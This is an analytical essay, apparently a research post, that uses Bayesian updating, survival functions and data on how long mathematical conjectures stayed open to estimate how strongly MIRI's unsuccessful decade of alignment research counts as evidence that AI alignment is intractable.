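That fraction is the upper limit on belief in hardness. With illustrative priors of 20% for hardness, 60% for immaturity and misdirection together, and 20% for readiness, it is 20 / 80, or 25%. Better-funded work along the same lines would have brought f closer to zero and belief closer to 25%, but could not have raised belief above that.

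The ceiling also limits the likelihood ratio between an intractable and a tractable problem. If the problem is tractable, the probability of failure is at least the share of tractable cases that are immature or misdirected. The ratio can therefore be at most

1 + p(ready) / [p(immature) + p(misdirected)]

The earlier jump from 10% to 90% needed a ratio of 81. Anyone who updates that far must have thought the ready hypothesis at least eighty times as probable as immaturity and misdirection combined. That is hard to defend for a field whose leading researchers doubted they could yet name their problem precisely.

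Further failure would be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what changes in the meantime. Another ten years of the same approach without the missing concepts would not change the ceiling. But if the concepts arrived in 2040 and able people still made no progress with them, immaturity would become a worse explanation and hardness a better one. If a group with different assumptions succeeded, that would refute hardness, while its failure could count against misdirection. If nobody has solved alignment by 2063, the hardness hypothesis is true by definition, or nearly so, whatever the reason for MIRI's failure.

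Misdirection makes failure within the decade nearly certain, but not completely, because MIRI changed direction once, in 2017, and might have abandoned a bad assumption when it did. If a misdirected group had a 5% chance of noticing its mistake and still finishing in time, failure favours hardness over misdirection by a factor of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. One decade of failure therefore barely changes the relative odds of the two explanations, though several decades would add up.

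The value of f may matter more. The ready hypothesis includes cases in which the approach was right but the staff was far too small, so failure was likely anyway. Christiano's doubts about MIRI's chances are a reason to think f was high. If f was close to 1, the failure hardly changes any of the four probabilities.

### Blame for a failed bundle

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar difficulty for more than a century. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because to get a prediction they have to combine it with assumptions about their instruments, the surrounding conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point, writing that hypotheses face the evidence "as a corporate body".

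Gershman (2019) discusses the discovery of Neptune as a case in which astronomers successfully saved a theory by changing an assumption. Uranus had strayed from the path they calculated using Newton's laws and the assumption that they knew of every planet large enough to disturb it. They kept the laws, dropped the assumption, and found Neptune when they searched for another planet.

For MIRI, the bundle combines the claims that alignment is tractable, that the necessary concepts were within reach and that the approach was sound. Together, they imply that enough competent work should have succeeded. The ready hypothesis is that the whole bundle is true, and each of the other three hypotheses is that a different part of it is false. A person who reasons "they worked on it for ten years and failed, so it must be intractable" has rejected one claim in the bundle without explaining why the others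 should be kept.

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), offered a rule for dividing the blame. He argued that the standard Bayesian solution begged the question against people who think the problem has none. His alternative isolates what one learns from the bare fact that the bundle is false. Let T be the claim that alignment is tractable, and let A be the remaining assumptions, that the concepts were within reach and the approach was sound. Learning only that T and A are not both true changes the probability of T to

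P(T | not both) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

How much the failure should lower one's belief that the problem is tractable depends heavily on P(A | T), one's earlier confidence in the approach supposing that the problem is tractable. Suppose two people both thought alignment 80% likely to be tractable, but one put P(A | T) for MIRI's approach at 25% and the other at 90%. After the failure, the first should think alignment 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.8, or 75%, likely to be tractable, and the second 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.28, or 29%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more someone trusted the other assumptions, the more the failure should lower their belief in tractability.

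Strevens's rule gives the same ceiling as before. Since P(A | T) × P(T) is p(ready), the rule puts the probability of tractability at [p(immature) + p(misdirected)] / [1 − p(ready)]. The remaining probability goes to hardness and equals the ceiling. The real update should be smaller, because a sound approach can still fail through bad luck or too little work, so MIRI's failure did not prove the bundle false.

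So the failure gave MIRI's researchers, who had trusted their approach, more reason to become pessimistic about alignment than it gave their critics. A critic who always thought the approach was hopeless cannot consistently cite its failure as strong evidence that the problem is intractable.

*The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Strevens's solution with an older Bayesian treatment by John Dorling and favours Dorling's. The choice matters little here. If failure is equally probable under hardness, immaturity and misdirection, ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities. If failure also rules out the ready hypothesis, ordinary updating gives the same answer as Strevens's rule.

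A more practical criticism is that no rule of this kind identifies the faulty assumption. Mayo argued in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that Bayesian reconstructions do not help solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. In her view, scientists often do solve such problems by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Her criticism applies with some force to MIRI's decade of work, because the relative probabilities that the Bayesian calculation gives to the problem being hard and the research being misdirected are the same ones that were put into it.

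MIRI's secrecy makes it difficult to test its assumptions separately, because that would require knowing what they were and where the work failed. According to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Yudkowsky has linked to some corrigibility papers that he considers failures, but the post's writer knew of no detailed analysis of why MIRI's approaches failed.

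### The no alternatives argument

Failure to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) studies a case from physics, where scientists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, such as string theory, partly because they have looked hard for alternatives and found none. If few alternatives exist, the theory they have is more likely to be right.

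Their model has one variable for the number of suitable alternatives and another for difficulty, which covers how complicated the problem is, how clever the scientists are and what mathematical, experimental and computing resources they have. It assumes that more alternatives make a failed search less likely and that greater difficulty makes it more likely. Under these and a few other assumptions, they proved that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the existing theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The proof holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

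The proof shows only that the theory's probability rises, and the rise may be small. Dawid and colleagues pointed out that the failed search also makes it more probable that the problem is too complicated for current science, and that the probability of this explanation may rise more than the theory's.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that the theory has no alternatives, and that it is adequate with probability 90% if it has none and 30% if it has some. Its starting probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. The search is as likely to be difficult as easy, and searchers miss existing alternatives 90% of the time if it is difficult and 20% if it is easy, which averages to 55%. The search therefore fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55, or 64%. Failure raises the chance that there are no alternatives from 20% to 0.2 / 0.64, or 31%, and the probability that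 the theory is adequate from 42% to 49%. It also raises the probability that the search was difficult from 50% to 72%.

The inference from MIRI's decade of failed work to intractability has the same structure. People searched for a way to align AI and found none, so perhaps there is none that humans can find. Immaturity and misdirection correspond to the difficulty variable, because they explain the failed search without implying that there was nothing to find. The phrase "too complicated for our current science" could describe a problem that needs concepts from 2050 or one that people will never solve unaided. Dawid and colleagues didn't need to separate these cases, but anyone deciding whether to fund more theorists does.

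Their theorem assumes that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014) pointed this out in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proved a more general version. Independence would be implausible for alignment, since a problem with very few solutions probably also offers more ways to go wrong. The ceiling on belief in hardness does not depend on this assumption. Someone who suspects that hard problems tend to mislead people would give the four hypotheses different prior probabilities and then do the same calculation.

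Another objection is that the no alternatives argument carries much weight only if one tunes the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives in an implausible way. According to Dawid's later summary, Menon (2018) made this objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. The original paper had suggested basing such priors on a research programme's record, since scientists have some reason to think that alternatives are scarce if similar theories from the same programme have repeatedly passed their tests.

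When MIRI began, alignment theory had no record of how often a decade of searching misses a solution that exists. Soares could list conceptual advances, but no one had ever aligned a superintelligence. Estimates have to come from solved problems in other fields, where people know how long the solutions took.

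## Choosing a distribution of solution times

Applying those records to MIRI requires an assumption about how the chance of a solution changes over time, which a distribution of solution times expresses in numbers. Ten years without an answer is fairly strong evidence of intractability if most solvable problems of this kind are solved early, but almost no evidence if nobody could have finished in the first ten years anyway.

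For now, "intractable" means that unaided human researchers would not solve alignment however long they worked. To keep the arithmetic simple, the models below treat MIRI's work as the only human work on the problem and measure it in years, although years are a poor measure of effort. Parameters without a named source are invented.

### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a problem is still unsolved after t years. It starts at 1 and falls over time. The hazard rate is the chance that a problem is solved in the next small unit of time, if it hasn't been solved yet. If the hazard rate is 5% a year, a problem that is still open has roughly a 5% chance of being solved in the coming year.

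Either function determines the other. Adding up the hazard from the start of work to year t gives a total, H(t), and

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

A hazard of 5% a year for ten years adds up to 0.5, which leaves a survival probability of e^(−0.5), or 61%.

Since failure is certain if the problem is intractable, the likelihood ratio after t years without a solution is

1 / S(t)

S has to describe only tractable problems. The prior already accounts for possible intractability, so including it in S as well would count it twice.

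For a single failed decade, only S(10), the height of the curve at ten years, matters. Two people who both put S(10) at one half must double their odds of intractability, even if one expects an answer by year fifteen and the other thinks it could take a thousand years. The rest of the curve matters if the problem stays unsolved for longer, or for estimating what another decade of work might achieve.

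### A constant hazard

In the simplest model the hazard is a fixed number k. Then H(t) = kt, and the survival function is

S(t) = e^(−kt)

A constant hazard k gives an exponential distribution of solution times with a median of ln 2 / k, so a hazard of 6.9% a year gives a median of ten years. At that rate, the probability that a tractable problem is still unsolved halves every decade, so the likelihood ratio in favor of intractability doubles.

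Radioactive decay times follow an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, as Ord explained in *The Lindy Effect* (2023): the time still to wait does not depend on the time already spent waiting. This is a strange assumption for research. Someone who kept to a median of ten years would, after a century of failure, still give the next decade a 50% chance of success, provided that the problem was tractable at all.

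They would also have become nearly certain that it wasn't, because the likelihood ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024. Both results arise because the hazard is treated as known in advance. No one can then conclude from failure that the problem takes longer to solve than they thought, so the whole surprise counts against tractability.

### An unknown hazard

Nobody in 2013 knew the hazard for alignment. Suppose half of all tractable problems like it have a hazard of 20% a year and the other half 1%, so the average at the start is 10.5%. After ten years, 14% (e^(−2)) of the first group and 90% (e^(−0.1)) of the second are still open. A problem that is still open is then 87% likely to be from the second group, and the average hazard among open problems has dropped to 3.5%, although no individual problem's hazard has changed.

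Instead of two possible hazards, one can allow a continuous range. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice. It gives a hazard of k the density

g(k) = s^a × k^(a−1) × e^(−sk) / Γ(a)

where s is a number of years, a controls the shape, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average hazard is a/s. To find the overall survival function, take the exponential survival function for each k and average over all the values k might have, from zero to infinity:

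S(t) = ∫ e^(−kt) g(k) dk = [s^a / Γ(a)] × ∫ k^(a−1) e^(−(s+t)k) dk

The integral on the right equals Γ(a) / (s + t)^a, so Γ(a) cancels and

S(t) = [s / (s + t)]^a = (1 + t/s)^(−a)

Statisticians call this the Lomax distribution, a form of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, used the same integral to forecast events such as earthquakes. The Lomax distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, so very long solution times stay plausible.

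If the hazard k has a gamma distribution g(k) with shape a and rate s, the expected hazard after t years of failure is a / (s + t). With a = 1 and s = 10, it is 10% a year at the start, 5% after ten years and 1% after ninety. This decline follows from Bayes' rule. Failing for t years has probability e^(−kt) if the hazard is k, and multiplying g(k) by that factor and normalizing gives another gamma distribution, with s + t in place of s. Each year of failure therefore shifts weight from high hazards to low ones. As Ord points out, the problem itself doesn't change, but observers learn that it probably was never an easy one.

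The problem could even be getting easier. Ord showed that if the hazard rises as a fixed power of time but its scale is unknown, the overall distribution can still have a heavy tail. Alignment researchers might therefore improve every year while an outside observer, seeing no solution, rightly lowers their estimate of the chance that one will come in the next year. This effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, which may matter to anyone who expects AI systems to speed up research at that pace.

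Heavy tails of this kind also require hazards arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard were known to be at least 1% a year, the curve would eventually fall like an exponential. The Lomax curve therefore includes some problems that are only technically tractable. With a = 1 and s = 10, about one in a hundred takes more than a thousand years.

### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was studying how to prioritise research, proposed a different starting point in 2014. His example problems included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, each problem has a threshold D, and the only uncertainty is about its size. Spending D units of resources solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing.

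He was considering problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test for this degree of ignorance, he suggested that no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30% of the probability. An exponential distribution with a median of ten years fails badly, with 70% of its probability between 3.7 and 37 years. The Lomax distribution with a = 1 and s = 10 also fails, with 52% between 3.2 and 32 years. Anyone who uses either distribution for alignment is therefore claiming to know quite a lot about how long it should take.

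Cotton-Barratt's simple alternative is the log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of D the same probability between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. With years in place of resources, the survival function between those limits is

S(t) = 1 − ln(t/x) / ln(y/x)

If the range is 1 to 1,000 years, each factor of ten contains a third of the probability, which is close to his 30%. After ten years, S is 2/3 and the likelihood ratio is 1.5. He offered the curve as a crude approximation to a smoother one, since nobody believes the probability drops abruptly to zero at either end.

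He also worked out the chance of success from the next small unit of resources, after z units have failed. For the log-uniform distribution it is

1 / [z × ln(y/z)]

and for a Pareto distribution with shape a it is

a / z

After ten failed years, the log-uniform range gives a 2.2% chance of success in the next year, and a Pareto distribution with a = 1 gives 10%. The Lomax hazard, a / (s + z), is only 5% then, but it approaches a / z once z is much larger than s. Under the a / z rule, a fixed amount of extra work is a tenth as likely to succeed after a hundred years as after ten.

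Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a Pareto distribution implies that the problem is certainly solvable, whereas some problems are impossible. That objection doesn't apply if we use the distribution only for the hypothesis that the problem is tractable and treat intractability as a separate possibility.

Another of his objections, which is more serious for MIRI, is that the a / z rule always leaves some chance of immediate success, though people can often see that they are nowhere near a solution. For example, nobody expects another $100 spent today to deliver fusion power. MIRI in 2013 was still trying to state its problem precisely, so its chance of finishing that year was presumably much lower than a smooth curve through the whole decade would suggest.

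Known bounds also complicate the choice of distribution. If a task includes a predictable 1,000 units of work, it can't be finished with less. If people already have a slow, reliable method that takes 100,000 units, probability concentrates there. Cotton-Barratt warned that when a problem has several parts, one may account for nearly all the difficulty, so finishing the others hardly helps.

### How the curves separate

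The exponential and Lomax examples both have a median of ten years, so both give a 50% probability of a solution within MIRI's decade. Their predictions for later years differ in almost every respect.

| Years without a solution | Likelihood ratio, exponential (median 10) | Likelihood ratio, Lomax (a = 1, s = 10) | Likelihood ratio, log-uniform (1 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
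| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 32 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 11 | 3 |

Under the exponential distribution, the tenth decade of failure doubles the odds of intractability, as the first did. Under the Lomax distribution, the tenth decade raises the likelihood ratio from 10 to 11, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1. After a century of failure, a 20% prior belief in intractability would rise to 99.6% under the exponential, 73% under the Lomax and 43% under the log-uniform range.

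Heavy-tailed solution times weaken the evidence from later decades of failure much more than the evidence from the first, and MIRI's failure covers only the first. Heavy tails are therefore a good reason to discount a century of failure but a poor reason to discount a decade. A low likelihood ratio for MIRI's decade has to rest instead on the claim that success within ten years was unlikely even if the problem was tractable.

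The same curves forecast what a second decade would bring. Given a failed decade and a tractable problem, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is

1 − S(20) / S(10)

| Distribution | Chance of a solution in the next decade | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 10 years |
| Lomax | 33% | 20 years |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 90 years |

The log-uniform range makes MIRI's failure the weakest evidence of intractability and also gives the worst prospects for the next decade. If a solution was always likely to take a very long time, ten years without one are unsurprising, and another ten will probably end the same way. Weak evidence of intractability therefore doesn't make another decade a good bet for a funder. For anyone worried about a deadline, as MIRI is, the forecast matters more than the likelihood ratio.

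All three forecasts assume that the problem is tractable. For someone who gave intractability a 20% chance before MIRI's work began, the overall chances of a solution in the next decade are 33%, 22% and 11%.

Some searches have the opposite pattern. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a case in which the chance of success on the next try rises while the overall chance of success falls. Suppose a letter is 80% likely to be in a desk with ten drawers and equally likely to be in each. The first drawer has an 8% chance of containing it. After five empty drawers, the sixth has a 13% chance, but the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%.

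Hope rises there because the searcher knows how many drawers are left. The log-uniform range is similar because it has an upper limit. A tractable problem has a one in three chance of being solved between years 1 and 10. If it is still open at year 10, it has a one in two chance of being solved by year 100, and it is certain to be solved by year 1,000. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, preferred a log-uniform distribution when there is good reason to expect success by some end point. Alignment has no obvious end point, so the upper limit of 1,000 years needs a justification, which nobody has given.

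### Rules that start from ignorance

Someone who finds all these parameters arbitrary might prefer a rule that needs none. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed starting with equal probability for every order of magnitude of a thing's lifespan. He then corrected for the chance of observing the thing at its present age and got a Pareto distribution with a = 1, under which it has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a rule that gives the same answer. If an event has not happened in T years of observation, the probability that it will not happen in the next t years is 1 / (1 + t/T). For a problem still unsolved after ten years of work, this gives a 50% chance of a solution in the next ten.

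This may be adequate as a forecast, but it doesn't show how far to update on the past ten years. That update needs a likelihood ratio, which requires the probability of a first decade of failure. Gott's starting distribution gives that probability no definite value, because it extends over infinitely many orders of magnitude and so has an infinite total.

An example from Sevilla and Erdil shows how badly the attempt can go wrong. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Both use Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the chance of an event in each trial as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One counts the decade as a single trial, and the other counts it as ten one-year trials. Before seeing any data, the first would have given a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, and the second would have given it 1/11.

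Applying the same rule to alignment, with solutions in place of earthquakes, turns those probabilities into likelihood ratios of 2 and 11. Monthly trials would give 121. The evidence for intractability would therefore depend on the length chosen for a trial, and would grow without limit as trials became shorter. The forecast chance of a solution in the next decade rises from 33% with a single ten-year trial to 48% with yearly trials, but only to 50% with monthly ones. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule does poorly when success should take a long time and the period of observation is short, which many people would say is true of alignment.

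Davidson, writing about AGI, dealt with this by choosing the first year's chance of success deliberately. He thought Laplace's 50% was implausibly high and favoured something between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He then asked how far the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020 should raise an initial 20% probability that it is impossible.

| Chance of success in the first year | Belief in impossibility by 2020, from 20% |
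|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 52% |

The same 64 years of failure are either nearly worthless or fairly strong evidence, depending on how easy the task looked at the start. With the settings Davidson used for this table, a first-year chance of success of 1 in 11 gives exactly the same survival probabilities at whole years as a Lomax distribution with a = 1 and s = 10. Choosing s therefore means choosing how likely early success was, and anyone who thinks MIRI had less than a 9% chance of solving alignment in its first year should use a larger s.

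### Missing concepts as stages

The exponential and Lomax distributions both make the first year the most likely year for a solution. Davidson found this unrealistic for AGI, which he thought was more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. The assumption is even less realistic under the immaturity hypothesis.

A natural way to model immaturity is to require several stages that people must finish in order. Perhaps somebody has to find the right concepts, then a formalism for them, then the central results, then a way to use those results in a real system. Suppose there are four stages, each with an exponential duration averaging ten years. The problem is still unsolved at year t if fewer than four stages are complete, which has probability

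S(t) = e^(−u) × (1 + u + u²/2 + u³/6), where u = t/10

The four terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one, two and three completed stages. At ten years, u is 1 and S is 0.368 × 2.667, or 98%. An exponential distribution with the same mean of 40 years gives e^(−0.25), or 78%. The likelihood ratio for a decade of failure is therefore 1.02 under the staged model and 1.28 under the exponential.

A decade without a solution therefore does little to distinguish hardness from this version of immaturity. Researchers would have to fail for about 67 years before the length of the failure alone favoured hardness by ten to one. Telling the two apart sooner would require checking whether researchers are completing the early stages.

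Assuming that a solution requires several stages has the opposite effect to assuming a heavy tail. A first decade of failure is weak evidence of intractability, and later decades are strong evidence. The likelihood ratio is 3.8 after 50 years and 97 after a century. As with the desk drawers, the chance of a solution in the next decade rises at first. It is 2% in the first decade, 13% in the second if the first has failed, and 24% in the third if the problem is still open. Someone who blames MIRI's failure on missing concepts can consistently be more optimistic about the next ten years than they were about the last ten.

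That optimism depends on knowing how long a stage takes and on treating the stages as independent, so that a slow first stage doesn't make slow later stages more likely. Davidson also assumed independence in his staged model and admitted that this was fairly unrealistic. If people are slow to find the right concepts for alignment, they may well be slow to find the formalism too.

To allow for this, let all four stages share a single unknown hazard, with the same gamma distribution as before (a = 1, s = 10). Averaging over the hazard gives

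S(t) = 1 − [t / (10 + t)]^4

After ten years S is 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%, and the likelihood ratio is 1.07. After a century S is 32%, and the ratio is only 3.2, compared with 97 when the hazard is known. Early failure is weak evidence because the work has stages, and later failure is still fairly weak evidence because nobody knew how fast the stages would go. Of the models here, this one seems closest to alignment as MIRI's researchers describe it, where basic concepts are missing and nobody can tell when they will be found.

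### Where "hard" begins

So far we have treated every problem as either tractable or one that nobody would ever solve. This division looks artificial if the distribution has a heavy tail, because a problem that would take five thousand years to solve counts as tractable even though it is practically impossible. We could instead use a single distribution for all problems and call a problem hard if it takes longer than some cut-off, c, to solve. Setting c to fifty years matches the definition of intractability used earlier.

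A problem that takes longer than c is certain to survive the first t years, as long as t is less than c. A problem that takes less than c survives them with probability [S(t) − S(c)] / [1 − S(c)]. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[1 − S(c)] / [S(t) − S(c)]

For the Lomax distribution with a = 1 and s = 10, S(10) is 1/2 and S(50) is 1/6. A cut-off of fifty years gives a ratio of (5/6) / (1/3), or 2.5, compared with 2 for the division between "solvable" and "never". The ratio is higher because problems that take centuries, which would nearly always remain unsolved after a decade, no longer count as tractable.

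| "Hard" means longer than | Belief before MIRI's decade | Likelihood ratio | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 33% | 4 | 67% |
| 50 years | 17% | 2.5 | 33% |
| 100 years | 9% | 2.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 2.02 | 2% |

Every row uses the same curve and the same ten years of failure. In each row the belief doubles, because Bayes' rule divides it by S(10). Two people could agree about how long alignment is likely to take and still quote likelihood ratios of 4 and 2, because one sets the threshold for "hard" at twenty years and the other at a thousand.

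The cut-off can also change which distribution seems to give the stronger evidence. With a cut-off of fifty years, the exponential with a median of ten years gives a ratio of 2.1 and raises belief in hardness from 3% to 6%. The log-uniform range gives a ratio of 2.4, up from 1.5 when "intractable" meant "never", and raises belief from 43% to 65%. With four stages averaging ten years each, the ratio is just 1.03, and belief stays at about 27%.

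A likelihood ratio for MIRI's decade means little without a stated cut-off and curve. Anyone can choose a cut-off to suit their decision, but the curve is a claim about how long problems take to solve, and nothing about alignment favors a = 1 or s = 10. Better values have to come from data, such as how long mathematical conjectures stayed open.

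## Checking the distribution against solved and unsolved problems

Mathematicians have fairly good records of how long it takes to settle conjectures, which are statements they suspect are true but have not proved. Nobody has such records for problems like alignment. Trefethen points out in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026) that one mathematician can pose a problem and another can settle it beyond dispute a century later. Fermat's Last Theorem took from 1637 to 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture from 1904 to 2002. With enough dates like these, we can estimate a survival function instead of inventing one.

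Conjectures are only roughly comparable to alignment, because a conjecture is a single exact statement and MIRI spent much of its decade trying to state its problem exactly. Whole theories, such as probability, are a closer match, but there are far fewer of them and their dates are harder to agree on.

### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland, writing in New Scientist, used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Another critic argued that waiting times from different centuries are not comparable, because the number of mathematicians has grown and their methods have improved.

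Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to answer both objections. They took about 160 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia and searched for the year each was stated and, if it had been settled, the year it was proved or disproved. They could not date 16. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

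The number of stated conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. World population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at nearly the same rate. The number of solutions grew faster, at about 3.5% a year.

This growth makes long waiting times hard to observe. A conjecture that took a hundred years to settle must be at least a hundred years old, and with 2% growth, people were posing only about a seventh as many conjectures a year a century earlier (e^(−2) = 0.135). If f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times τ, the distribution in the record is roughly

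P(τ) = C × e^(−0.02τ) × f(τ)

where C is a constant. Long waits are therefore rare in the record even if f has a heavy tail. Hisano and Sornette wrote that the growth "essentially hides the true distribution".

Hisano and Sornette also suspected that Wikipedia lacked many conjectures that were settled within a few decades. To reduce the problem, they removed all times under 20 years, leaving 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. The curves for solved and open problems then nearly coincided, apart from the four largest values. They took this as a sign that waiting times are close to exponential, but it is a weaker sign than it looks because the growth in new conjectures pushes both curves towards the same shape.

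Next they simulated the history of mathematics. Conjectures appeared at a rate growing by 2% a year, and each received a random waiting time from one of four families of distributions. For each family, they adjusted the parameters until the simulation resembled the real curves and gave about 42 solved conjectures for every 80 open ones. The best-fitting exponential distribution had a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years.

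A short calculation gives almost the same figure. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year and the hazard is a constant k, the ratio of solved to open conjectures eventually settles at k / 0.02. Under these assumptions, removing times under 20 years doesn't change the ratio. With those times removed, the list has 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, which makes k about 0.0105. The full list, with 60 solved and 84 open, would make k about 0.014, so the cut at 20 years affects the answer.

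The other three families were the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve (here with mean 4.2 and standard deviation 1.2), the inverse Gaussian (μ = 72.25, λ = 170) and the Burr type III (c = 0.5, d = 3). The last has the survival function

S(t) = 1 − (1 + t^(−0.5))^(−3)

Distributions with exponential-like tails seemed to fit slightly better than those with heavier, power-law tails, but the differences were not significant. Hisano and Sornette concluded they had too little data to choose between the four distributions. They preferred the exponential because it was the simplest.

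### What the four fits imply for a failed decade

The likelihood ratios in the table are new calculations, using 1 / S(t) as before, from the published parameters of Hisano and Sornette, who did not calculate such ratios themselves. "Intractable" here means that human researchers would never solve the problem. The last column treats alignment as a typical conjecture on the list and gives the chance that it takes more than fifty years to solve, given that the first ten years brought no solution.

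| Fit | Median wait | Likelihood ratio after 10 years | Likelihood ratio after 100 years | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 1.11 | 2.7 | 67% |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 1.06 | 2.7 | 63% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 1.00 | 4.9 | 62% |
| Burr | 15 years | 1.78 | 4.0 | 58% |

A 20% belief in intractability would rise to 22% under the exponential fit and 31% under the Burr fit. It would hardly change under the inverse Gaussian fit, which puts the chance of a conjecture being solved within its first decade at about 1 in 3,000.

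The ten-year ratios differ so much because the fits used no waiting times under 20 years, so each curve's first decade is an extrapolation that depends on the chosen formula. The curves are much closer in later years, which the data cover. All four imply that a typical listed conjecture still open after ten years has roughly a three in five chance of staying open past year fifty.

The lognormal and the Burr are heavy-tailed, and the other two distributions are not. The data cannot separate the four, so this list is not evidence that solution times have a heavy tail. That remains an assumption, and the two heavy-tailed fits give different ratios for a single failed decade, 1.06 and 1.78.

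The discarded conjectures provide a partial check. The cut removed 18 of the 60 solved conjectures because mathematicians had settled them in under 20 years, and it left 122 conjectures that had lasted longer. Given those 122, the inverse Gaussian implies only about 4 quick solutions. Gaps in Wikipedia's list can't explain why it has more than that, so the ratio of 1.00 is almost certainly too low. The lognormal implies about 23 quick solutions and the exponential about 27, which would mean the list is missing about 5 or 9. The Burr implies about 147, which would mean it is missing roughly 130.

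The fits also assume that mathematicians will eventually settle every conjecture on the list. If some of the open ones are beyond human ability, mathematicians settle the others faster than the fits suggest, and the likelihood ratios should be somewhat higher.

### The forecasts for P versus NP

Arbesman and Courtland gave P versus NP roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41% and called the earlier figure rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. Nobody solved the problem by then, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*.

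The 41% figure seems to be mistaken. Hisano and Sornette said they had combined the exponential distribution with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the figure equals 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53), the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within the 53 years to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

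The 41% also depends on the start date. Stephen Cook's paper introduced the question in 1971, but 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a letter that Kurt Gödel sent to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel asked, in effect, what would follow if a machine could find proofs quickly. Counting from 1956 instead of 1971 raises the 41% to 49% with the same distribution.

One missed forecast is weak evidence about the method behind it. The probability of no solution was 50% under Arbesman and Courtland's forecast and 89% under the corrected one, so the absence of a solution favours the corrected forecast by a factor of 1.8.

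The larger difficulty is that the hazard may not stay constant. In 2021, MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* reported that people considered P versus NP completely out of reach. Five years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about an algebraic relative of the problem, VP versus VNP, within hours of each other. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was 96% confident that P does not equal NP and had no idea whether a proof would come in a day or a year. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that he wrote a day later that he now felt a proof was "not far". A fixed hazard of 0.01 would put the chance of a solution in the next year at 1%, regardless of what had happened in the past month.

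### Later lists of conjectures

AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* presents a survival curve based on both the open and the solved conjectures. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts an open conjecture as unsolved for each year up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

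That half-life gives S(10) = 2^(−10/117), or 94%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.06. This agrees well with Hisano and Sornette's exponential and lognormal fits. However, both groups started from Wikipedia, so the agreement doesn't show that the list is representative. If Wikipedia's editors tend to leave out quickly solved problems, both estimates have the same bias.

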